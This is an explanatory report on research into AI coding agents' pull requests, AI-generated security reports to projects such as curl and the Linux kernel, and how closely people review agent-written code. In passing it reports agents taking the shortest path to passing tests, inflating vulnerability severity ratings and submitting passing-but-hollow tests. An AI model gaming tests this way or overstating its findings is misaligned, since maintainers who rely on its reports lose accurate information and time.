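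Researchers can use these records to find out which pull requests maintainers merged, how long merging took and what happened to the code afterwards. It's much harder to tell whether a pull request came from a stranger. The full dataset has fewer developers (72,189) than repositories, so many of them were probably using agents on their own projects. That is very different from the situation at Click.

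AIDev also misses a lot of agents' work. Khosravani and Mockus calculate that a census based on pull requests would miss 79% of the projects where they had found Claude Code from other traces. But AIDev's labels are mostly right. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) reports an audit of 325 merged pull requests that AIDev attributes to agents. An agent had made substantial changes in 88.9% of them, and 6.2% were a person's work.

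### Merge rates depend on who can merge

*Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) calculates how often projects merged each agent's pull requests in the AIDev dataset, excluding those still open. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) uses the same dataset to estimate how often projects reverted (undid) a change within 90 days of merging it.

| Who wrote it | Merged | Reverted within 90 days | Median lines changed |
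|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 85.8% | 6.1% | 63 |
| Cursor | 74.6% | 11.4% | 96 |
| Claude Code | 71.3% | 10.5% | 495 |
| Devin | 55.5% | 14.5% | 61 |
| GitHub Copilot | 55.0% | 12.5% | 76 |
| People | 82.6% | 11.5% | 52 |

The five agents have a combined merge rate of about 77%, compared with 83% for people. That average mostly reflects Codex, which wrote two-thirds of the agents' pull requests. Without Codex, the agents' rate is 58%.

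Codex may have written much better code than Copilot, but merge rates alone can't show that, because they also depend on who is allowed to merge. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined fixes for slow code that agents and people had sent to the same projects. Somebody other than the author approved 35% of the agents' pull requests and 53% of people's. Of those approved, 95% of the agents' and 96% of people's were merged.

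Projects merged 61% of people's unapproved pull requests but only 12% of agents'. In most of the human cases, the author merged their own work. At Airbyte, a tool for moving data between systems, other people approved only 17 of 162 human pull requests, but the project merged 152. They approved 72 of 169 agent pull requests, and the project merged 71 of the 169. Agents' pull requests there were independently approved four times as often as people's but merged less than half as often. Merge rates are therefore a poor way to judge whose code was better.

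Differences between projects can mislead in the same way. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) looked at files that set up servers and cloud services. Overall, projects merged 87.4% of undisclosed agent work, 78.9% of human work and 76.3% of disclosed agent work. Within the same project, however, the merge rate was 4 percentage points lower for undisclosed agent work than for human work, and 10.4 points lower for disclosed agent work. Undisclosed agents probably had the highest overall rate because people used them in projects that merge nearly everything. The gap between disclosed and undisclosed work could mean that disclosure counts against a contributor, but the two groups may also send different kinds of changes.

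Pull requests with human involvement have a higher merge rate. *Beyond Simpson's Paradox* (2026) implies a rate of about 48% when an agent both wrote and recorded the changes, 64% when a person recorded an agent's changes, and 82% when a person did both. People may improve agents' work, but they may also put in the effort only when a pull request looks worth saving.

### Rejected pull requests aren't always bad code

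Nakashima and colleagues also read the discussions of 654 rejected pull requests, 109 from each agent and 109 from people. In 67.9% of them, nobody gave a reason for the rejection. This happened to people almost as often as to agents.

Some of the known reasons for rejection are unrelated to the code. Devin automatically closes its own pull requests after a period of inactivity, which accounted for 32.1% of its rejections. Other pull requests came from people who were trying out an agent and never meant the result to be merged.

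*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) attributed 35.7% of 353 rejections to clear failures by the agent and 31.2% to other causes, and couldn't classify the remaining 33.1%. It concludes that agents' failures weren't the main cause of rejection. That reading is generous to the agents, since their failures caused slightly more than half of the rejections with a known cause.

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found incorrect code in only 3% of 600 rejected pull requests and incomplete code in 2%. Among those that someone had reviewed, the most common problems were duplicates, failed tests, and large or unwanted features. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), an early study of Claude Code, attributed 4.4% of 92 rejections to technical faults. These percentages are low partly because many rejections had no explanation, and researchers can't count bugs that reviewers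 noticed but didn't mention.

Whether the agent was at fault matters less to a maintainer. A correct fix that duplicates someone else's still takes time to read, and explaining why a project doesn't want a well-written feature can take longer than pointing out a bug.

### What happens after a merge

The best case against the complaints is Kraishan's study, which compares 33,596 pull requests by the five agents with 4,027 by people, from December 2024 to July 2025. It looks for security smells, patterns often associated with vulnerabilities, such as a password written directly into the code. These smells appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. Claude Code was the exception at 9.5%, but its pull requests were several times larger, which gave it more chances to include one. Per line of code, the differences between people and each agent were negligible.

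None of the agents left more follow-up work per line than people did in the 90 days after a merge. Kraishan measured this by counting later changes to the file that a pull request had altered most, then dividing by the number of lines in the pull request. Dividing by length gives large pull requests a low score almost automatically. Claude Code's typical score was about a tenth of people's, but its typical pull request was nearly ten times as long. Without that division, follow-up work was close to the human level for Claude Code and somewhat lower for Copilot.

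The revert rates in the table are also uncertain. Kraishan searched later changes to the same file for messages that looked like reverts, so may have counted reversals of somebody else's work, which could explain why the human rate is as high as 11.5%. But Kraishan used the same method for everyone, and the difference between Codex and Devin is large.

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, reached a less comforting result with newer data. They tracked every line that agents and people added to 182 projects between May 2025 and May 2026, and recorded when each was next changed or deleted. Overall, agents' lines lasted about as long as people's, but bug fixes changed agents' lines at a 49% higher rate, with a wide plausible range of 5% to 112% higher. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's.

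Xia and Miller also ran automatic security checks, which raised 14% more warnings per line for agents' code than for people's. Serious warnings were 51% more common. This conflicts with Kraishan's result, but the two studies used different detectors, projects and periods, and it isn't clear which difference explains the conflict. Agents did nearly half of the bug fixing on agents' lines, and people did the rest. Projects that merged more pull requests without review also had more rework of agents' code relative to people's, by about 6% for each additional ten percentage points. Skipping review may not be the cause, since those projects may be careless in other ways too.

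*Will It Survive?* (Rahman and colleagues, 2026) found that lines written by agents were later changed at a 17% lower rate than lines written by people in the same projects. To find out why studies of this kind disagree, Rahman and colleagues then reanalysed the same 854,139 lines in 88 ways, varying choices such as whether a large pull request counts for more than a small one. Code from agents that developers supervise, mostly Copilot, lasted at least as long as human-written code under nearly every method.

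Whether people changed Devin's code sooner than human code depended on the statistical method. They did in 15 of 22 versions of the analysis when it treated every line as independent. When it allowed for lines in the same project tending to change together, they did in only 3, which is no more than chance would produce. The finding that agents' code needs more corrections also depends on how researchers decide which later changes were corrections. Simple keyword rules agree poorly with human judgment, while language models agree with it about as well as a second person does. Xia and Miller used rules first and a language model for unclear cases, and their own check on 100 changes showed close agreement with a human. The higher correction rate is therefore a reasonable finding, but not settled.

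Even a reliable measure of survival wouldn't measure quality, because code can stay unchanged when it works, when nobody uses it, or when nobody understands it well enough to change it. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) examined 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents and found that being merged didn't reliably indicate good code. However, it didn't compare them with people's merged bug fixes, which aren't always good either.

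All the evidence on follow-up work and reverts comes from code that somebody chose to merge. Maintainers merged 11 of the 1,786 pull requests that Vanderose and colleagues counted as slop, so almost none of it can affect these results. If agents sent twice as much rubbish and maintainers caught all of it, the merged code would look just as good. The finding that agents' merged code holds up fairly well therefore partly reflects the work of reviewers, and it is consistent with maintainers' complaints about how much they have to reject.

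### Patches that improve

Kraishan's sample ends in July 2025, and coding agents have improved a great deal since then. In de Icaza's more recent account of SwiftTerm, AI-written fixes went from plainly wrong to roughly right. He adds that many agents still take the shortest path to passing a test without considering the rest of the library. When a contributor disappears after sending an important fix, de Icaza sometimes finishes it himself.

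De Icaza is an experienced programmer who likes AI tools and pays for the best ones, and he describes only one library. He admits that his approach would be hard to scale to projects whose few core maintainers are already stretched. But his reason for welcoming imperfect patches probably applies elsewhere. He writes that each one comes from a user who ran into a real problem, so it is a better guide to what needs fixing than his own wish list. A contributor who asks an agent to find something to fix in a project they have never used may send equally good code, but the patch isn't evidence that anybody needed the fix.

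## What have AI-generated security reports done to the people who receive them?

AI-generated security reports used to waste maintainers' time because so many of them were wrong. Since early 2026 most have been right, at least on the projects whose maintainers have described them. Correct reports have turned out to be harder to deal with, because somebody has to fix the problems. The best-documented case is curl, a program and library for transferring data that runs in phones, cars and televisions. Daniel Stenberg, who founded and leads curl, writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the project received an email on 5 November 2026 reporting 45 vulnerabilities. It came from a scanning service that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs for open source projects. The curl team decided that only five were vulnerabilities, but another 36 were real bugs.

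### Why maintainers can't just close a report

A maintainer who wrongly dismisses a vulnerability report leaves users exposed to a flaw that at least one stranger knows about, whereas wrongly closing a pull request usually means losing an improvement. Opponents of AI have urged Stenberg to ignore AI-generated reports on principle, but he says this would be a disservice to curl's users, or even a betrayal.

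Even trivial flaws are hard to dismiss. Known vulnerabilities have numbers, called CVEs, in a public catalogue. The curl project can issue its own, but if it refuses one for a real flaw, the reporter can appeal and somebody else will issue it. Stenberg and a few colleagues also sell support for curl, so they have contracts to honour, while most volunteers don't have that obligation or the income.

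People normally report security flaws to maintainers in private, so that a fix can reach users before attackers learn of the flaw. A maintainer therefore can't ask the wider community for a second opinion, as they could with a puzzling pull request. The job of assessing reports falls to a few trusted people, seven in curl's case, who know the software well enough to tell a flaw from intended behaviour. Outsiders often can't tell the difference, and Stenberg says people commonly report something odd that curl's documentation already describes or warns about.

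### From false reports to real ones

curl used to pay for good reports through a bug bounty, with up to $10,000 for a critical vulnerability. The money also attracted people who pasted in whatever a chatbot had told them. Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, complained that these reports were hurting and exhausting the team. In a talk at the FOSDEM conference in early 2026, he put the share of valid reports at one in 20 or 30, down from about one in six. He wasn't dismissing the technology, though. Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, notes that he also talked about flaws that AI had found and other tools had missed.

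Suppose each report takes an hour to check. The team then spends six hours per real vulnerability when one report in six is valid, and 20 to 30 hours when only one in 20 or 30 is. A detailed report that turns out to be wrong may take longer than an hour.

The curl project announced the end of its bug bounty in January 2026 and closed it on 1 February. It also moved its security reports to GitHub. Stenberg (2026) soon called that move a mistake in *curl security moves again*. On 1 March, curl returned to HackerOne, its previous platform, but did not bring back rewards.

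The bad reports had mostly stopped. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) puts the share of confirmed vulnerabilities at 15–16%, at or slightly above its level before AI. At the same assumed hour per report, finding a real vulnerability once again takes about six and a half hours of checking. But reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. If curl had received 100 reports in part of 2025, and one in 25 was valid, the team would have spent 100 hours checking them and had four vulnerabilities to fix. Twice as many reports at the new rate of valid reports would mean 200 hours of checking and 31 vulnerabilities. Checking time per valid report would have fallen by about three-quarters, but the team would have had twice as much to check and nearly eight times as much to fix.

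Fixing a flaw also takes longer, because someone has to write the patch, find out when the flaw first appeared, write a public advisory and agree on the details with the reporter.

Ending the bounty can't fully explain the improvement, though it probably put off some people who were only after the money. When Stenberg asked other projects whether they had noticed the same trends, maintainers from more than two dozen said yes, including Firefox, Python and git. The poll was unscientific, and maintainers who were receiving a flood of reports were probably keener to answer. Still, one change at curl is unlikely to have improved the reports sent to so many projects, and better models are the more likely cause.

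### A month without reports

In *curl summer of bliss*, Stenberg (2026) announced that the curl project would take no vulnerability reports in July. By May it was receiving more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Stenberg has worked on curl full-time since 2019, typically for 50 hours a week, and was now working more than ever. For the first time, his wife had said she was concerned about his hours. He described the pressure as mostly mental. The team could have ignored the reports, he wrote, but felt responsible for software it had helped put on billions of devices.

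The maintainers felt relieved within days and went back to reviewing pull requests that had been waiting because vulnerability reports had "sucked all the air out the room". Counts of reports don't capture this delay. The same few people handle both jobs, so an urgent report takes time away from checking the code that contributors and their agents submit.

No emergency came up during the month, although Stenberg couldn't rule out that attackers had benefited. The project had promised to keep serving customers with support contracts, and no new company bought a contract. Stenberg concludes that commercial users weren't worried. Many may not have known that they depended on curl, or that the project was taking a break.

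The relief didn't last, and by October Stenberg wrote that all the key maintainers felt overloaded and that the project had to act to survive. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Over 90% of recent submissions fell below high severity. Public reporting gives attackers slightly more time to exploit these flaws, which Stenberg regrets but sees no way to avoid. He expects the change to spread the work among more people, but not to reduce the work per report.

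By November the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, according to Stenberg. As of May, curl had published 188 in its entire history.

### When everyone finds the same bug

The Linux kernel's security list, a private address for reporting flaws, went through a similar change. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, who helps handle its reports, as saying that the list received two or three a week about two years earlier. That rose to about ten a week, with the increase coming from AI slop, and then to between five and ten a day in 2026. Most of the 2026 reports were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers.

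The list also began receiving duplicates every day, as different people found the same bug with similar tools. People who report privately can't see each other's reports, whereas a contributor can search a project's public pull requests before sending another. In May Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the list "almost entirely unmanageable". He complained that people were spending all their time forwarding reports or answering duplicates, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*.

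The Linux kernel's *Security bugs* documentation tells anyone who used AI to find a bug to treat it as public, because several researchers often report the same bug on the same day. Reporters should still withhold the reproducer, the code or steps that trigger the bug, until a maintainer asks for it. The reasoning seems sound. If several researchers found a flaw on the same day, an attacker with the same tools could have found it too, and keeping it private mainly stops other researchers from learning that it has already been reported.

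The documentation also asks for short plain-text reports and a tested fix, on the grounds that many AI tools are better at writing code than at evaluating it. Even a wrong fix saves maintainers time, because it helps them understand the bug.

Neither curl nor the kernel is a typical volunteer project, because some of curl's maintainers are paid through support contracts and companies employ many kernel developers. The kernel project could find extra people when the reports multiplied, but a project with one unpaid maintainer may have nobody else to help.

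### Project Glasswing and the unfixed findings

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, in which it and about 50 partners used a model called Claude Mythos Preview to look for vulnerabilities in important software. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open source projects. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found 23,019 possible vulnerabilities by 22 May and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical severity. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those. They judged 90.6% to be valid and confirmed 62.4% as high or critical severity.

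Anthropic then reported findings to maintainers privately. Some maintainers asked for findings without waiting for the checks, and Anthropic sent 1,129 unchecked ones. Others asked it to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

Openwall (2026), which hosts a mailing list on open source security, preserves the May figures from Anthropic's public dashboard. Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

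| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities reported to projects | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patches Anthropic knew of | 97 | 629 |
| Reports without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Many reports were recent, and maintainers normally have 90 days before the details become public. Its count probably missed some patches that projects released without an announcement. And its reports were adding to the work of maintainers who already had too much to do.

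By November, the 90 days had passed for all 1,596 early reports. Even if all 629 known patches had fixed problems from that group, fewer than 40% of those reports would have led to a patch. Recent reports therefore can't account for most of the gap. Missed patches and invalid findings could explain some of it, and overload probably explains a good deal.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found it suspicious that maintainers had patched so few of the project's findings, and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. Anthropic has since published more. About five months into the project, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, went through its ledger of individual findings, which listed 202 fixes, while the dashboard showed 421. The ledger also listed 245 withdrawn findings, which made Garrity doubt Anthropic's claim that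 91.4% of checked findings were valid. But 245 is only about 9% of the 2,736 entries, so the withdrawals alone don't contradict that claim. The withdrawals outnumbered the fixes mainly because so few findings had been fixed.

Garrity's comparison of severity ratings is more damaging. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. A volunteer who can fix two bugs this month needs to know which two matter most, and Claude's ratings are a poor guide. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, but the ledger is public, so others can check the count.

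### What curl made of the findings

curl's experience also suggests why outside reviewers and maintainers might disagree. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, describes a scan that somebody with access to the model ran for the project in May. The resulting report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The security team spent hours on them and agreed with one, which it rated low severity. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were limitations that curl's documentation already explained. An outsider could reproduce all three and reasonably think they were flaws. The report also described about twenty ordinary bugs, with barely any false alarms.

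OpenAI's models probably produced a similar batch. An engineer from Trail of Bits, a security company working with OpenAI, spent a week on curl and reported 22 issues. As of 12 June, the project was treating one as a confirmed vulnerability, according to Stenberg (2026), in *\[Daniel's week\] June 12, 2026*. Years of testing had already removed many of curl's easier bugs, so other projects may get a higher share of serious findings.

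A tired team that stopped reading reports because of these low rates would risk missing serious flaws. On 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic used the company's scanner to find one of curl's worst flaws in a long time. In rare conditions, the flaw could let a malicious server run its own code on the machine of someone uploading a file. The team confirmed it within hours and brought its next release forward by two weeks. That release also fixed 21 less serious vulnerabilities.

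### Did patches or help come too?

Many of the 45 findings in November came with a suggested patch. A few were almost exactly right, but more often somebody had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. One finding had the problem backwards, and its suggested change would have introduced the vulnerability it described. Stenberg spread the findings over several days to reduce the impact on the team. When he wrote about them, eleven of the bugs still needed attention, and he wondered whether curl should stay in the programme if the findings remained so trivial.

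Anthropic has also partnered with Alpha-Omega, an open source security project that helps maintainers sort through reports. According to TNW (2026), the company later set aside $35 million in credits for work that includes patching.

In May, Anthropic compared open source patching with the results of Claude Security, a tool it sells to businesses. Businesses had used it to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, more than three times as many as Anthropic knew open source projects had patched by November. Anthropic attributed the faster pace largely to businesses fixing their own code, whereas open source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

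## How closely do people review what agents submit?

curl's security team has to look at every vulnerability report, but a maintainer can merge or close a pull request without writing a word about it. In mid-2025 most agent-authored pull requests on popular projects had no recorded review. By early 2026 projects were reviewing the ones they merged about as often as they reviewed people's, though often the only reviewer was the person who had run the agent. Some studies suggest that reviewers also become less attentive as they see more of agents' work, but none of them separates volunteers from paid staff.

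### What a missing review means

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, looked for review comments on 33,596 agent-authored pull requests from the AIDev dataset. They found none on 61.4%. Only AI agents had commented on another 22.7%, and a person visibly took part in the remaining 15.9%.

Some projects review hardly anything, so the high overall share of agent code without a recorded review doesn't show that maintainers are more careless with agents than with people. Duma and colleagues therefore also compared 9,616 agent-authored pull requests with 5,574 human ones from the same projects. In these projects, 28.9% of the agents' pull requests had no review, compared with 34.5% of people's, and a person took part in reviewing almost the same share of each (30.1% and 30.8%). Subtracting these projects from the total leaves about 24,000 agent-authored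 pull requests, 74% of which had no review, so the high overall figure comes mainly from projects outside the comparison. The lack of review there still matters, because people who use those projects get the code regardless of how human contributors are treated.

In the matched projects, the kind of review differed more than the amount. People alone handled 8% of the reviewed agent-authored pull requests and 25% of the reviewed human ones. About a quarter of people's comments on agents' work were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% of their comments on people's work. Somebody who gives such an instruction may have read the code closely, or may only have noticed that a test failed. The other comments included both technical feedback and remarks like "lgtm" (looks good to me), which Duma and colleagues put in one category because they couldn't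 reliably separate them.

The lack of a recorded review is just as hard to interpret. A maintainer who reads every line before merging leaves the same record as one who merges without looking. The sample also includes rejected pull requests, so if a maintainer recognises one as AI slop and closes it without comment, it counts as unreviewed even though the maintainer made a decision about it. The share of pull requests that no person looked at could therefore be anything up to about 84%, including those on which only AI agents commented. The share that nobody read carefully could be even higher, because a one-word comment counts as a review.

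### Does the operator count as a reviewer?

*On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) found a much starker contrast in an expanded version of the same dataset. Of the merged pull requests opened from a person's account with an agent's help, 79.0% had no comment or review from anyone else. The figure was 19.8% for merged pull requests by people with no known agent, and 1.3% for pull requests from agents' own accounts, whether merged or not.

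Some of the gap between 1.3% and 79.0% probably comes from counting the same kind of checking in two different ways, so it doesn't necessarily mean that maintainers accept agents' code without review unless the account has a bot label. Gao and colleagues left out comments by whoever had opened the pull request. When Copilot opens a pull request from its own account, a review by the person who assigned the task counts as outside feedback, but the same review wouldn't count if that person had opened the pull request themselves.

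The researchers also found that, among people using agents, those with no earlier code in the project got the least review. Nobody else had commented on 87% of their merged pull requests, compared with 61% for the contributors who owned the most code. Many of those with no earlier code may have been new team members with permission to merge their own work, or regulars who had contributed under other usernames, which the researchers didn't try to match. Projects merged 85% of this group's pull requests, in about four hours on average, and maintainers don't usually accept strangers' work so often or so quickly. The result therefore probably doesn't show that projects merge strangers' agent-written code almost unseen.

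*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) ran into the same problem and reported both readings. The study sampled 3,000 GitHub projects with at least ten stars and pull requests from both agents and people, and retrieved the full history of 2,860. For each project, it identified who had taken part in reviewing the merged pull requests, then averaged the results across projects.

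| People who took part in the review | Agent-authored | Human-authored |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the agent's operator | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

If the operator counts as the author, someone independent took part in reviewing about 25% of agents' merged pull requests and 48% of people's. If the agent counts as the author, its operator counts as an independent reviewer, and the figure for agents rises to about 66%. Both ways of counting are defensible. The first seems right for a contribution from outside, since the operator wants the project to accept it. The second is fairer to a maintainer who runs an agent on their own project and checks the code before merging it.

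### Projects started reviewing more of it

The share of projects that merged all their agent-authored pull requests without human review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026, according to Agarwal and colleagues. This share could fall even if nobody became more careful, as long as projects merged more of these pull requests. A project that merges ten in a month is less likely to leave them all unreviewed than a project that merges only one.

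The share of individual pull requests merged without human review doesn't have this problem, and it fell even further. In mid-2025, over half of merged agent-authored pull requests had no human review. By February 2026 the share was roughly 12%, slightly below the rate for people's pull requests, which held steady at about 14%. Part of the fall may have come from more cautious projects adopting agents later, but a change this large probably also reflects different reviewing habits. Duma and colleagues' data end in August 2025, so their 61.4% figure predates most of the fall.

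Merging also slowed down. In May 2025 the typical merged pull request from an agent had waited about 20 minutes, and by early 2026 the wait was two to three hours. For those written by people, the typical wait rose from about five hours to eight. This may be because maintainers are reviewing more carefully or because they have more pull requests to get through.

Most of the added review seems to have come from operators. The share of projects where the operator was the only reviewer of the agents' work fell modestly, so review by outsiders spread much more slowly than review overall. An operator who used to merge their agent's work without comment and now leaves a comment first would improve the figures a lot without adding any independent check.

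Projects were also selective about which agent changes they reviewed. Over the whole period, they merged 69% of agents' test changes without human review, 41% of their refactorings (reorganising code without changing what it does) and 25% of their bug fixes. For people's changes, the rates ranged only from 8% to 14%. Agarwal and colleagues interpret this as a judgment about risk, which is reasonable because a bad test doesn't directly break anything for users. But maintainers rely on automated tests to catch later mistakes, and a test that passes whatever the code does gives them false confidence in the changes that follow.

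### Thinner review for the busiest accounts

AI developers' own projects are a useful comparison because they adopted agents early and mostly have paid staff. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined more than 2,000 public repositories belonging to 224 organizations. It counted a pull request as reviewed only if a person other than its author had formally reviewed it, a stricter test than Agarwal and colleagues' main measure.

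People reviewed about 80% of ordinary contributors' merged pull requests that had no trace of AI, the same share as in early 2024. The rate for those with traces of AI was typically about eight percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight, so a few prolific contributors probably account for it.

Review was thinnest for 42 accounts that the researchers call fleet operators, each of which had at least 300 pull requests merged in a single quarter, or more than three a day. Other people reviewed fewer than 30% of these accounts' merged pull requests, or about 40% in a fixed set of active repositories. The researchers chose the accounts by volume, not by evidence of AI use, and people reviewed only about half of such accounts' work in early 2024, before coding agents were common. Reviewers already struggled to keep up with accounts that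 submit this much, and agents may have made the problem worse.

By June 2026, reviewers wrote 46% as many comments per thousand changed lines as in early 2024 on work without detected AI, and 36% as many on work with it. Bodkin and colleagues take this as a sign of reduced attention. But over the same period, the amount of code the typical regular contributor submitted nearly tripled. If both changes applied to one person whose AI use went undetected, their work would have received about 30% more comments in total. This calculation is rough because the two figures describe somewhat different groups, but it suggests that reviewers are spreading their effort over more code rather than simply giving up.

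*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) seems to point the other way. It analysed 278,790 conversations about specific pieces of code in 300 projects, and found that conversations lasted 11.8% more rounds when people reviewed agents' code than when they reviewed other people's.

The extra rounds may mean closer scrutiny, or only that reviewers had to repeat their requests. The count also includes agents' replies, which could inflate it because an agent can answer every remark immediately. Only 6,519 of the conversations involved people reviewing agents' code, and the sample excluded pull requests that nobody commented on. People may well have longer discussions about the agent-written code they comment on, but leave more of it without comment.

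### What makes reviewers willing to start

These records can't show what reviewers were thinking, so *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, recruited through LinkedIn and the email addresses of open source reviewers. Almost four in five had reviewed at least ten pull requests that they considered mainly AI-written. The sample wasn't random, and people with strong feelings about AI were probably more likely to answer.

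One question asked how likely respondents were to accept a change without further explanation if it had passed the automated tests. The table gives the share who answered "likely" or "very likely" for six of the eight kinds of change.

| Kind of change | By a person | By AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| New tests | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Refactoring | 52.3% | 19.7% |
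| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The AI version of the question always came second and was specifically about extra explanation from a human, so the gaps probably overstate the effect of authorship, but the order of the rows is still informative. Reviewers were reluctant to accept a security change from anyone, and the largest gap was for refactoring. Passing tests can't fully establish that a refactoring leaves behaviour unchanged, as it is supposed to, so the reviewer has to trust whoever submitted it.

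This caution doesn't match what projects did. Only a fifth of respondents would readily accept an AI-written refactoring without more explanation, yet projects in Agarwal and colleagues' sample merged 41% of agents' refactorings without recorded human review. The survey respondents and the people merging in these projects are different groups, and the person who merges an agent's work is often the person who asked for it. People may also be more careful when answering a survey than when short of time.

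Most respondents set conditions for reviewing AI-written work. Two-thirds wanted the automated tests to pass first, 57% wanted a clear description, and 42% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. About 65% said a vague or generic AI-written description would make them delay or skip a review. Only 19% applied the same criteria regardless of who wrote the code.

When the contributor was a newcomer, their behavior during the review mattered most. Some 82% said a professional response to initial feedback would influence them strongly, and 81% said the same of evidence of testing. Only 23% gave much weight to an active GitHub profile, and 21% to a stated wish to keep contributing or become a maintainer. Rahman and colleagues argue that it is hard to respond well to feedback without understanding the change. That argument is weaker when contributors don't write their own replies.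 De Icaza's contributors paste his comments into a chatbot and return the output, so they may look responsive without understanding the change.

The survey's most useful idea is "reviewability debt", the work that shifts to the reviewer when a pull request looks finished but its purpose, scope, testing or ownership is unclear. Suppose an agent reorganises a date-handling module and all the tests pass, but the contributor hasn't explained why the change was needed, tested dates before 1970 or offered to fix later problems. A careful maintainer has to work out the purpose, write the missing tests and decide whether to take on maintaining the code. This would take an hour even if the code were correct. One respondent said it feels unfair to save the author ten minutes by taking an hour of a reviewer's time.

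### Plausible code takes more checking

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from the same survey, reports that about 53% of respondents had high or very high trust in people's pull requests before reading them, but only 16% had that much trust in AI-written ones.

They also said they needed more evidence before approving AI-written code. For that code, 55% considered it sufficient to have reasoned through the critical cases themselves, compared with 29% for code written by people, and fewer relied on test coverage than they did for people's code. If they were unsure about part of a change and had no time to check it, 44% said they would block it if AI wrote it, compared with 19% if a person did.

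In open-ended answers, respondents said it is hard to check code that looks right when they lack reliable context and nobody clearly takes responsibility for it. When a person wrote the code, a reviewer can often save time by asking why a line is there or by relying on the author's knowledge of that part of the program. Without those shortcuts, the reviewer has to work out more of the code alone. Someone who reviews agents' code as carefully as these respondents say they do will therefore get through less of it in an evening.

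Agarwal and colleagues collected similar accounts from engineering blogs and Reddit threads and used a language model to sort 3,100 of them. Some developers wrote that clean, polished code made them lower their guard, while others said they had learned to distrust it and read every line. Agarwal and colleagues used these opinions to develop a theory that reviewers with a heavier load read less closely and that polish makes mistakes harder to notice. They present the theory for others to test, and some of the posts may be AI-written.

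### Is anyone measurably paying less attention?

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of a decline in how closely people review agents' work. Among 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-authored pull requests, the approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Between the earliest and latest tenth of reviews, comments on specific lines fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

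Approval of the agents' pull requests may have risen simply because the agents got better. Yu and colleagues didn't measure code quality, and they acknowledge that rising approval would be rational if it had improved. Their attempts to rule this out help only a little. The pull requests didn't get smaller, but better code isn't necessarily shorter. Approval of people's work in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general, but this would also be expected if only the agents improved. Approval followed a reviewer's experience more closely than the date, which is better evidence that the reviewers changed. But experience and date are hard to separate because each reviewer gains experience as the months pass.

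Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation, meaning that reviewers check less after a run of good experiences. Their main reason is that the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most. But a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has little to comment on, so better code would produce the same pattern. Finding that reviewers missed more bugs in later reviews would have been stronger evidence.

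The typical time from a pull request's opening to its review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. That includes time when the reviewer is asleep or working on something else, so the increase doesn't show that reviewers read more carefully. Yu and colleagues think the queue grew while active reading shrank, but they measured the total wait and not the time spent reading.

Agarwal and colleagues describe their trend as the opposite of this one, but both could be true, because a project can start reviewing pull requests that it used to merge without review while its regular reviewers spend less effort on each. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), another study of habituation in AI code review, found a change in reviewers' behaviour, but not the deterioration in the language of their reviews that research on habituation would predict.

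### Tired, gone or just quiet

Habituation can lead a well-rested reviewer to stop checking an agent that has been right fifty times. Fatigue is a separate problem and doesn't always stop a reviewer from finding bugs.

The evidence of exhaustion is mostly self-reported. In Agarwal and colleagues' collection, one developer described being "more drained" after a few hours of reading AI-generated code than after spending twice as long writing code. Rahman and colleagues asked about unequal effort in their survey, and 55 of the 128 usable answers described strain or frustration at being passed work. These accounts are credible, as is Stenberg's account of curl's summer. But they don't show how common exhaustion is, because people with nothing to complain about are less likely to write a post or answer an optional question. They also don't show that tired reviewers let more bad code through.

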